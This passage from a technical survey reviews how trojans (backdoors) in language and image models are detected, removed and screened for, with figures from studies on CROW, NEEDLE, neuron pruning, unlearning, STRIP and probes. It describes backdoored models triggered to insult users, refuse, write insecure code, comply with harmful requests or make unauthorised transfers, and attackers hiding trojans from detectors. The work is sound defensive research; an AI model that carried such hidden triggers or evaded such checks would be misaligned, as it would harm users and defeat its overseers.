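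Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On the direction score, prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that came close to it were 3.7 above. They ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the ranking scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, so the method also gives some information about triggers that are fixed phrases, but less.

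The ranking can help only if some of the prompts are related to the trigger. Another language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any trojan, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers because they would expect any large collection to contain such topics. That expectation is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject. The public model must also be free of the same trojan, or the two models will agree on the triggered prompts too.

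Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and adds a penalty during training to keep the trojaned model's activations close to those of the public model. The penalty applied to ordinary prompts and to prompts that nearly matched the trigger, but not to the trigger itself. They report that the penalty could not hide the trojan without weakening it.

Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for signs of this in a model they had trained with a semantic trigger, and found only weak evidence. Triggered examples made up about 5% of their training data, compared with half of Microsoft's, which may partly explain the result. A defender therefore can't rely on memorised text when the trigger is semantic and few training examples are poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that their method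 could strengthen the weak signs of memorisation, so the two approaches may work better together.

Activation matching gives the defender a list of suspicious prompts, but the defender must still work out what the prompts have in common before training the trojan away. Knowing what the trojan makes the model do may not make this much easier. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the behaviour when they tried to recover semantic triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with simple, artificial trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

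## Removing trojans from language models

Trojans are harder to remove from language models partly because text allows so many possible triggers. Meta's Llama 2 language models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a three-token trigger has about 33 trillion possible forms. Testing a million of them a second would take about a year. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, which no list of strings can capture.

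The target may also be a behaviour instead of a label, such as insulting the user, refusing to help or writing insecure code. Researchers measure the behaviour by searching the replies for keywords or asking another model to judge them, so attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare across studies.

### Safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that trojans can survive three kinds of training that developers already use to make language models behave well: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them. As Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.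 If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who pruned large filters in image networks.) A method that works on a small model may therefore fail on a large one, and most of the experiments below used models with 4 to 13 billion parameters.

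### Perturbing internal activations

Ordinary adversarial training changes a model's input, so it can miss a trojan if the search never comes close to the trigger. Latent adversarial training changes the activations inside the model instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model at a chosen layer into a first part f and a second part g, and minimise

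sum over examples of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a clean input, y is the correct output and L is the loss. At each step, the method finds the change δ to the activations that increases L the most, then trains the model to output y despite that change.

Adding a perturbation δ to a layer's activations could reach a silent unit that fine-tuning misses. If the unit outputs zero on all clean text but has a large outgoing weight, adding δ to its output activates the trojan without a trigger, and the resulting error gives that weight a gradient. The choice of layer matters because a unit in a later layer may stay off despite the perturbation, and its outgoing weight then gets no gradient.

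Casper and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has seven billion parameters. They planted eight trojans, each with a keyword as its trigger and a nonsensical string as its target, using 25 poisoned examples per trojan. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing the fourth of its 32 layers. For comparison, they either perturbed the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) or added random changes to the activations.

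The results depended on the fine-tuning data. Latent adversarial training gave a better trade-off between trojan removal and normal performance than perturbing the embeddings with one collection of conversations, but a worse one with another, even though the trojans were the same. Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on the trojan's output rather than the attack success rate, so it is unclear how often the triggers still worked.

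In some runs the loss on the trojan's output fell, so the model had become more likely to produce it. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation, including the random ones, for certain settings and stopping times. The training data contained no triggers, so training didn't penalise the trojan, and a change that helped the model withstand perturbations could also have strengthened it. Casper and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. A recipient who can't measure the ASR would not know whether a run had weakened or strengthened the trojan.

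### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

CROW is a regulariser designed specifically for trojans in language models. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, compared a clean and a trojaned Llama-2-7B and found that the trigger made the trojaned model's activations change abruptly between early and middle layers. (This Min is not the one who proposed feature shift tuning.) They therefore penalise such changes, using

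consistency loss = average over layers and tokens of 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))

where h_l is the list of activations for a token after layer l. The cosine is 1 if two consecutive lists point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when no layer changes the direction at all.

CROW has no triggered text to train on, so it simulates the disruption. It shifts every number in the input embeddings by 0.1, up or down, whichever increases the consistency loss. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

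ordinary training loss + α × consistency loss on the shifted input

with α usually set to 5.5. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows results for two of the models, averaged over five attacks. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by a helpfulness score from 0 to 10 that another language model assigned to answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

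| Model and target | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, negative replies | 57% / 2.7 | 30% / 5.5 | 2% / 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90% / 5.0 | 63% / 4.8 | 7% / 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, negative replies | 53% / 3.4 | 43% / 5.3 | 2% / 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85% / 5.2 | 78% / 5.1 | 2% / 4.5 |

CROW removed far more of the trojans than fine-tuning did. It seems to raise helpfulness in the two rows with negative replies, but only relative to models the attack had already damaged. One trojaned Llama-2-7B scored only 1.0 for helpfulness before any repair, so its owner could probably have noticed a problem without the trigger. In all four rows, CROW scored 0.2 to 1.4 points lower on helpfulness than plain fine-tuning.

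Min and colleagues also argue mathematically that if each layer changes its input very little, a small disturbance at the start can't grow as it passes through the model. But the penalty applies only to clean text and slightly shifted versions of it, so a layer can leave all such text unchanged and still respond strongly to a trigger. If the trojan depends on a unit that outputs zero on this text, the unit adds nothing to the consistency loss and has no gradient to guide the shift towards it. Units in language models rarely output exactly zero, so real trojans may be easier to reach, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

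CROW did less well in later tests. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, applied it to two newer four-billion-parameter models. On Gemma 3, CROW lowered the mean ASR from 99.5% to 5%, but the model's performance on standard tests fell by 15%, and the share of harmful requests to which it gave harmful answers rose by 20 percentage points. On Qwen3, the ASR was still 63%. Li and colleagues tested CROW against trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it lowered the mean ASR over five models only from 65% to 45%.

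The strength of the penalty may explain part of this gap. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, raising α by 1 lowered the ASR from 20% to below 3%, but a recipient who did not know the trigger would not have known to raise it. On a code-writing model, increasing α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the ASR from 0.9% to zero but also lowered the helpfulness score from 4.0 to 3.2.

Some of CROW's effect on Gemma may also have come from its learning rate. Kim and colleagues ran CROW at its recommended rate of 0.001, five times the rate they used for plain fine-tuning. High learning rates remove more trojans and do more damage even without a special penalty.

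### Removing a direction from the weights

NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method from October 2026, edits the weights directly instead of training the model. To use it, the defender must already know the trigger and how to insert it into a prompt, and must be able to see what the trojan does. Kim and colleagues suggest first finding the trigger with a detector such as Microsoft's scanner, but they did not test the two together.

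The method relies on a trigger shifting the model's activations in a consistent direction. It works as follows:

1. Run 100 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger, and average the activations at each layer. The difference between the averages, after some adjustment, gives the trojan's direction b.
2. Compare answers in which the model refused harmful requests with answers in which it complied. This gives four directions associated with refusal.
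3. Edit the output weights of layers 12 to 34 so that they no longer write anything along b, while leaving what they write along the four refusal directions unchanged.
4. After editing each layer, correct any drift in the refusal directions that the earlier edits have caused.

The third step replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions. To see how this works in two dimensions, suppose that b is (0.6, 0.8) and that there is one refusal direction, (1, 0). Then u is (0, 0.8). A column of weights (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along b, so the edit subtracts (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (0, 2.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). The new component along b is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the component along the refusal direction is still 2.

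If b lay entirely within the span of the refusal directions, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible. The closer b is to that span, the more the edit must change the weights. Such overlap is common. For a trojan that insults the user, the cosine between b and the four refusal directions averaged 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen.

The correction in the fourth step uses a squared-norm penalty, the same kind as weight decay. Because there are more weights to fit than examples, the penalty is used to select a single solution with small coefficients, not to weaken the trojan.

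Kim and colleagues tested three targets: the reply "You are stupid!", a refusal, and computer code containing a planted secret key. Each target had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a phrase giving the current year. The table shows averages over these six trojans. "Ability lost" is the relative fall in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, so a negative figure is an improvement. "Harmful answers" is the percentage-point change in how often the model complied with harmful requests.

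| Repair | Gemma: ASR | Ability lost | Harmful answers | Qwen: ASR | Ability lost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | – | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 |
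| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 |

BD-VAX is a blind method. It plants new trojans in copies of the model, finds the parts that change most, suppresses those parts in the original and then fine-tunes it.

NEEDLE had the lowest ASR on both models and changed their ordinary behaviour least. But its lead over fine-tuning with the trigger, the only other method given the trigger, comes from only one of the three targets, code. Fine-tuning with the trigger left the code trojans with an ASR of 84% to 92%, but reduced the ASR to 1% or less for all the insult and refusal trojans. On Qwen, it did much better than NEEDLE against the refusal trojans, with an ASR of 0.5% compared with NEEDLE's 12% and 16%.

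The choice of examples probably explains that failure. The attacker had trained the models with code trojans to answer triggered requests normally unless the user asked for code. For the repair, Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into 100 general instructions, but the models already answered most of these correctly, so there was little to correct. NEEDLE, by contrast, estimated its direction from coding requests. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests might have removed these trojans too.

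The extra steps to preserve refusals more than halved the increase in harmful answers when removing one insult trojan from Gemma. Removing only the trojan's direction increased harmful answers by 14 points. Protecting a single refusal direction as well reduced the increase to 12 points, and the full method reduced it to 6. Editing all the layers removed the trojan completely but raised the loss of ability from 0.2% to 4%.

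NEEDLE also reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, though Kim and colleagues tested only one trojan at that size. They did not test whether further training could restore a removed trojan, or whether an attacker could design a trojan without a single consistent direction.

### Pruning neurons with a recovered trigger

In critical neuron isolation pruning, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, the defender tries to recover a trigger before removing the trojan. The method assumes that the trojan makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the defender needs to know the attacker's general purpose in advance but not the trigger.

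The search for the trigger starts with three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests. It repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model's output on those requests more like its output on harmless ones. The method then compares average activations with and without the recovered trigger. A neuron counts as critical if the trigger raises its activation by more than both a set amount and a set percentage, or, in some layers, if the trigger reverses the activation's sign by a wide enough margin. The method shrinks the weights of these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, almost to zero.

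In Li and colleagues' tests across five models and four attacks, the mean ASR fell from 65% to 2.9% with the recovered triggers and to 2.5% with the attackers' own triggers. The highest ASR with a recovered trigger was 9.4%, on Llama-2-7B. The models kept about 97% of their performance on conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On Llama-2-70B, the largest model in any of these studies, the mean ASR fell from 57% to 7%.

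Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour left a mean ASR of 23%. The ASR was more than 50% on both Llama models but no more than 3% on the Gemma and Qwen models. On Gemma, fine-tuning did slightly better than pruning.

Li and colleagues' settings use the original trigger, although they say the defender doesn't need it. The search keeps a candidate only if its attack success rate is at least 90% of the original trigger's, which a real recipient of the model wouldn't know. They also helped the defence by setting the limits for critical neurons separately for each model.

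The recovered triggers were mostly garbled strings unrelated to the real triggers, but pruning based on them disabled the real triggers too. As with image patches, a successful search doesn't prove that the model has a trojan. Min and colleagues used a similar search to make a clean Llama-2-7B comply with 63% of harmful requests.

Li and colleagues also found that the trojans responded to parts of their triggers. On Llama-2-7B, "BadMagic" had an attack success rate of 70%, "Magic" 36% and "gic" 32%. If parts of a trigger also work, a search has many more chances to find a string that activates the trojan. But the comparison has no figure for harmful requests without a trigger, so some of the compliance may have come from general damage to the model's safety training.

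### Unlearning one trojan to remove others

A defender who knows one trigger can train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, June 2026) studied whether this also removes trojans the defender doesn't know about. If it does, a defender could plant a trojan, and removing it might also remove the attacker's.

Eight trojans were planted together in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, two put it in all capitals or all lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. For one trojan at a time, the model was then trained on ordinary web text, with that trojan's trigger added to 1% of the samples and the text otherwise unchanged.

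In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trojan or either of the capitalisation trojans also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it, so the effect came from the unlearning, not from further training alone. General ability hardly changed. The score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that TrojAI used, was 62.6 before removal and between 62.1 and 62.7 afterwards.

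The two fixed sentences were the exception. Their mean ASR stayed close to 100% after other kinds of trojan were unlearned, and unlearning one sentence did not reliably remove the other. A fixed sentence is one of the simplest targets an attacker could choose, so a defender can't assume that removing more complicated trojans will also remove simple ones.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each unlearning run moved the activations in every part of the model. They compared these movements with those from a run aimed directly at the trojan in question:

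distance = sum over parts of |movement in this run − movement in the direct run|

When the distance fell below a certain level, the ASR dropped sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between distance and ASR averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Some of this correlation is expected, because every run starts with a high ASR and far from the direct run, and the calculation includes many steps from the same run. The distance also compares only the sizes of the movements, so two runs that push a part of the model in opposite directions can look identical. A recipient couldn't use the distance as a test, because calculating it requires the trigger, which they don't know.

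The more realistic test used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German trojans during the original training. Bouger and colleagues planted the other six trojans themselves. In the eight-billion-parameter version, unlearning either language trojan removed the other, and unlearning the lower-case trojan weakened both. Unlearning a trojan that the defender planted can therefore help remove one that somebody else planted much earlier.

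All these triggers were three strange words in a row, however, and the models may simply have learned to ignore that pattern. In one test of a different form, Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive trojan's trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trojan then had little effect on the emoji trojan, although unlearning the emoji trojan did weaken the French one. They point out that these two trojans were a poor choice because other pairs affected each other more strongly.

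The method also uses far more text than CROW's 100 examples. Each removal run used 20 batches of 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens each, or about 84 million tokens in total. Only about 200 of the passages contained the trigger.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

All the language-model results so far are for fixed strings. Even the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", which sounds like a topic, was a literal phrase in Li and colleagues' experiments. There is much less evidence on semantic triggers, which are based on meaning. Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that some of them were easier to train away, so they aren't necessarily harder to remove, even though they are harder to find.

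An image experiment suggests that the kind of trigger can affect how well a method works. Casper and colleagues planted four trojans triggered by patches and four triggered by natural features that already appeared in some photographs. They compared latent and ordinary adversarial training by the range of trade-offs each offered between removing trojans and keeping accuracy. By this measure, latent training's improvement was 68% greater than ordinary training's for patches and 1.5% greater for natural features.

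The closest test for language models is the August study by Huang and colleagues, which used Qwen3-8B as an agent that can read files, send emails and make bank transfers. Some triggers were properties of the whole request, such as being in Arabic or in formal, bureaucratic English. Others were a particular city or a range of internet addresses in the agent's instructions. The triggered actions included deleting a directory, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money.

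Huang and colleagues tried planting a second, known trojan on top of the original and then removing the new one. In 115 experiments, the planting alone erased about 56% of the originals. Of the others, 15 survived fully, 10 survived in part, and 19 were rerouted, meaning that the old trigger now set off the new trojan's action.

They then trained the model to behave normally when its input contained the known trigger. In one version, the model just completed the user's task. The original trojan's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 such runs, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four points. In the other version, the model reported the trigger, declined the attacker's action and then completed the task. This was less reliable, with the original trojan's ASR below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

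An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several trojans at once. When a model contained two to four trojans, planting another erased only 36% of them. Unlearning still worked well. After Huang and colleagues removed the trojan they had added, 19 of 21 results for the original trojans were below 5%. When they assumed the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that trojan directly, 52 of 60 results for the other trojans were below 5%. Unlearning the internet-address trojan was least effective against the others.

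No original trojan survived fully when the defender's trigger was of the same type, such as when both were cities or both were languages. Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before each malicious action, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think this shared phrase explains why the new trojan replaced the old one. A real attacker would have no reason to use the defender's phrase, so the pattern may not hold outside the experiment, and planting one trojan of every likely type may not be enough.

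Results were mixed across trigger types and don't show whether language and style triggers are easier or harder to remove than the others. All the experiments used one model, which completed only 50% to 69% of its ordinary tasks before anyone altered it.

A low ASR did not always mean the model no longer detected the trigger. The models trained to announce the known trigger still detected it every time, although they no longer carried out the action. Huang and colleagues examined the activations of one agent that had stopped responding to its original trigger. Ordinary words dominated its likely next words through to the final layers, but traces of the trojan remained among the ten likeliest at intermediate layers. Further training might reconnect such a trace to the attacker's action, but an activation probe, which looks for patterns inside the model, might also detect it.

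## Screening inputs while the model is in use

A recipient who can't remove a trojan can leave it in the weights and check every input instead. This avoids the hardest part of trigger search, because the attacker has to supply the trigger and the screening software only has to assess each input it receives. The software can reject a suspicious input, alter it so that the trigger stops working, or correct the model's response.

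### Blending inputs with clean images

Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any image, whatever else the image shows. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this reliability to detect triggered inputs. If someone superimposes a second picture on a clean photograph, the network should become unsure what it shows. If the photograph has a trigger, the network should keep giving the target label. STRIP checks each incoming image in four steps:

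1. Draw N clean images at random from a trusted set and blend each one with the incoming image.
2. Run the network on every blend and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ. This is zero when the network is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

The recipient can set the threshold with clean images alone, by running the first three steps on them, fitting a normal curve to the average entropies and choosing the value that only 1% should fall below. In a digit-recognition network, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.074, and the threshold was 0.026. STRIP then missed 1.85% of digits with a small square as the trigger. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% lowered this to 0.75%. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, STRIP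 missed none of the triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

STRIP doesn't assume a small trigger, so it can detect some trojans that Neural Cleanse misses. It worked when the trigger was a faint cartoon covering the whole image, but the margin was narrow. The highest entropy for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035.

It is much weaker against triggers that work only on certain classes, such as a yellow square that affects only stop signs. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that succeeded on 98% of images from seven chosen classes but on no more than 20% from two others. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference.

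The same idea works on text if the software replaces words instead of blending images. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) describes this version, which relies on the trigger surviving the replacement. If the software replaces half the words at random, a one-word trigger survives in half the copies, but a five-word trigger survives intact in only about 3%.

### Adding noise

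A weakness of STRIP's score, not clear from its description, is that it measures how unsure the network is about each blend rather than whether the labels differ between blends. If the network confidently reads one blend as a 3 and the next as a 7, the entropy is near zero for both, just as it would be if the image had a trigger.

*An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)* (Liu, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative, TrojDef, which adds random noise to several copies of the input and counts the labels the model gives them. It compares p₁, the share of copies with the most common label, with p₂, the share with the second most common. If six copies get the labels 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 8, then p₁ − p₂ = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If all six get the same label, the difference is 1. TrojDef scales this difference by the strength of the noise and flags the input if the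 result is too high.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the difference is exactly 1 for every triggered input and lower for every clean one. The proof assumes that the network makes no mistakes on clean images, the trigger never fails, and the number of copies is infinite. It also assumes that the noise cancels the original image and replaces it with a random draw from the training distribution. Each copy of a triggered input is then a random image with the trigger on it, and the network always gives it the target label.

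Real noise doesn't do this, and strong noise can destroy the trigger along with the image. TrojDef therefore adds noise only to the blue channel, inside a square of random size and position, and adjusts the noise to the brightness of the image. Noise in the red or green channel worked much worse. TrojDef also detected a trigger confined to the blue channel.

The table shows the share of triggered images that each method missed when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of clean images. The pretrained networks learned the trojan during a short round of further training.

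| Network and trigger | STRIP | TrojDef |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, bottle | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Traffic signs, four triggers | 100% | 0–0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained, bottle | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| Birds, pretrained, face | 100% | 1.15% |
| ImageNet, pretrained, face | 80% | 52% |
| ImageNet, pretrained, watermark | 81% | 45% |

TrojDef may perform better on ImageNet than these results indicate. The triggers succeeded on only 28% and 43% of images, so many of the images that TrojDef missed may have been harmless.

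STRIP's total failures are probably related to its threshold. In one CIFAR-10 network, it caught every triggered image at a 1% false-alarm rate but none at 0.75%. A threshold below zero would explain this jump, because entropy can't be negative and STRIP would then flag nothing. Gao and colleagues had this problem when they tried a false-alarm rate of 0.05% on digits.

### Dropout as a measuring tool

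Dropout left trojans working in the earlier repair experiment even when it ruined the normal task. That makes it a poor cure, but the same difference can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, run the network once without dropout and three times with it, and calculate

score = confidence without dropout − average confidence with dropout

where both terms refer to the class that the network chose without dropout. Suppose a network is 98% confident about a clean image, and its confidence in the same class falls to 45%, 10% and 35% under dropout. The average is 30%, so the score is 0.68. For a triggered image, the three figures might be 97%, 99% and 95%, which gives a score of 0.01. A low score therefore suggests a trigger.

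Across seven attacks, this method detected an average of 99% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 96% on traffic signs and 93% on Tiny ImageNet. STRIP did about as well against simple patches on CIFAR-10, but caught only 5% of images with a warping trigger and 1% with Adaptive-Blend. Both of these attacks include training images that have the trigger but keep their correct labels, which teaches the network to respond only to a precise trigger. STRIP blends another picture into the image, which can spoil such a trigger, while dropout changes the network and leaves the image intact.

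The false-alarm rates were high, averaging 12% to 19% on clean training images. They would probably be higher in use, because Li and colleagues set the threshold so that a quarter of their separate clean images fall below it, and new inputs should resemble those images more than the training images. They designed the method for a trainer who wants to find poisoned data, and they chose the dropout rate partly by comparing the whole training set with the clean images, which a recipient of the model can't do. One TrojAI team adapted the method for finished models, using five runs with dropout, but Reese and colleagues give no separate score for the adapted version.

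### Blurring the trigger away

A defender can also alter every input slightly in the hope that the trigger stops working. The same TrojAI team, from Boston University, blurred images before classifying them, and also tried removing fine detail by filtering out high frequencies. Both treatments assume that triggers are fine-grained patterns.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that triggers can be detected by the high frequencies they add to an image. Natural images change gradually from pixel to pixel, so most of their energy is at low frequencies. A patch adds high frequencies because it has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them by making neighbouring pixels differ more. A detector that looked for these high frequencies caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images, although none of those triggers were in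 its training data. Its accuracy implies false alarms on about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 detector flagged more than 60% of clean traffic signs when it was applied to them without adjustment.

Detecting sharp edges is easier than blurring them enough to stop a trojan. In the toy classifier, a stop sign has a logit of −4 and the yellow square adds 8. Suppose the square is 5 × 5 pixels and the blur replaces each pixel with the average of the block around it. Ignoring the surrounding picture, the square still adds 6.0 after a 3 × 3 blur and 4.6 after a 5 × 5 blur, so the label still changes. After a 7 × 7 blur it adds only 3.5, which is too little to change the label, but on an image 32 pixels wide that blur would also obscure much of the sign.

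An attacker can also choose a smooth trigger, which blurring would barely change. Zeng and colleagues designed one with no unusual high frequencies. It succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-10 images, while clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

### Learning from other trojaned models

STRIP and TrojDef rely on fixed rules about how triggered inputs behave. SRI's team in TrojAI trained a second network to learn the rules from examples. This network compares the model's activations on the incoming image with those on 300 reference images, then either rejects the image or corrects the activations so that the model gives the right label. The order of a model's neurons is arbitrary, so the team built the second network to treat them the same way in any order. This allows it to learn from relatively few models and then work on new ones.

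The team trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch trojans, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images from each trojaned model. The table compares its results with those of simple weight pruning in TrojAI's 2024 round for repairing image classifiers.

| Method | ASR | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
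| Input rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning scored barely above the 0.50 that a method would get by changing nothing. Correction did better than rejection, partly because a wrongly suspected image can still get the right label. Correction's fidelity was probably 0.94 rather than 0.97. Reese and colleagues give 0.94 in their text, and the other columns support that figure. If half the models had trojans and all were nearly perfect before treatment, those columns imply fidelities of 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94.

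Correction works better when the reference images are clean and come from the model's own domain. In a separate test, correction with such images left trojaned models with an ASR of 17.8% and an accuracy of 97.2%. With images from another domain, the ASR rose to 29.0% and accuracy fell to 90.2%. Including five triggered images among the 300 references raised the ASR to 25.7% without affecting accuracy, so a recipient who collects references from incoming data could accidentally weaken the defence.

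This is still one of the strongest results for a recipient who doesn't know the trigger. But the method first needs a large collection of trojaned models with known triggers. SRI's collection contained only traffic-sign classifiers with patch triggers, so the scores don't show how well the method would handle triggers that warp the image, or a different task.

### Probes in language models

A language model's activations can also reveal that a prompt has set off a trojan. Reese and colleagues tested linear probes, which are among the simplest ways to read activations. They averaged the activations at the end of prompts that set off the trojan, did the same for other prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction.

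Probes trained at every layer for each trojan in 40 language models reached a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, using the best layer for each trojan. The AUC measures how well the probes distinguish between prompts, not between whole models. These figures are slightly optimistic because the best layers were chosen using the test prompts.

The attacker's training method made the biggest difference to the probe's AUC. The mean best AUC was 0.998 when the target text always came directly after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. It may be lower in the second case because the model doesn't have to prepare the target as soon as it reads the trigger, which is when the probe takes its measurement.

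For nearly all the trojans, the probes stopped improving after about the fourth layer. In one version of the test, the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising that word. Probes on the model's input were then no better than guessing, but probes on the best layers did as well as before. The signal therefore appears early enough to stop the model before it writes anything.

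However, every probe was trained on prompts containing the trigger it later had to detect. These triggers were fixed phrases, so a recipient who knew them could search each prompt for them instead. The experiment shows that the activations contain a strong signal, but not that a recipient could find it without knowing the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reported similarly strong signals for the French and German trojans in the Gaperon models. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the model from switching language. Such features could still work for screening, though they are little use for repair.

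Antoun and colleagues also used the known triggers to choose the features, and the autoencoders worked best when their training text contained many triggers. For the French trojan at one layer, the median F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 1.00 with triggers in 1% of the examples and 0.32 with triggers in 0.02%. They also cite earlier work on the French trojan in which ordinary probes that identify the language of the text missed the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so knowing the target is not necessarily enough to detect the trigger.

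Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with a clean imitation, a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They used it to rank prompts in a search, but it could also screen each prompt as it arrives. This would mean running two models instead of one.

### The cost of screening

Repairing a model lowers its accuracy once, but screening its inputs produces false alarms for as long as the model is in use. If a camera system classifies 10,000 images a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms a day, and a rate of 25% means about 2,500. If attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will be false. Somebody has to check the rejected images or accept that the system gives no answer for them, and both may be impossible in a moving car.

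Screening also takes time. On a traffic-sign network, STRIP needed only ten blends, but they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. TrojDef needs an extra prediction for every noisy copy, though a system with spare computing power can run the copies in parallel.

The recipient must also control the system that receives the inputs. STRIP needs the model's class probabilities and TrojDef needs only its labels, so both can work with a model on someone else's server. Dropout, activation correction and probes require access to the model's internals for every input.

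*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) objects that users remain exposed to the trojan while they wait for a screen to identify triggered inputs, which it calls unacceptable in sensitive applications. This objection is strongest when a system acts on the model's output before the check finishes. If the system waits, only the inputs that the screen misses do harm. At STRIP's miss rate of 1.85% on digits, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 61% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. But the screen would flag the other attempts, whereas failed attempts on a repaired model might go unnoticed.

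Those alarms could also help repair the model. Reese and colleagues suggest collecting suspicious inputs with a screen that needs little computation, then using them to correct the model offline. If one of these inputs contains the real trigger, the recipient can train the model to ignore that trigger without having to search for it.

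## What tests and proofs can show about removal

Most claims that a repair has worked rest on a count. The tester adds the planted trigger to some new images, runs the repaired model and records how often it gives the target output. Suppose it never does so in 300 tests. If the true ASR were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

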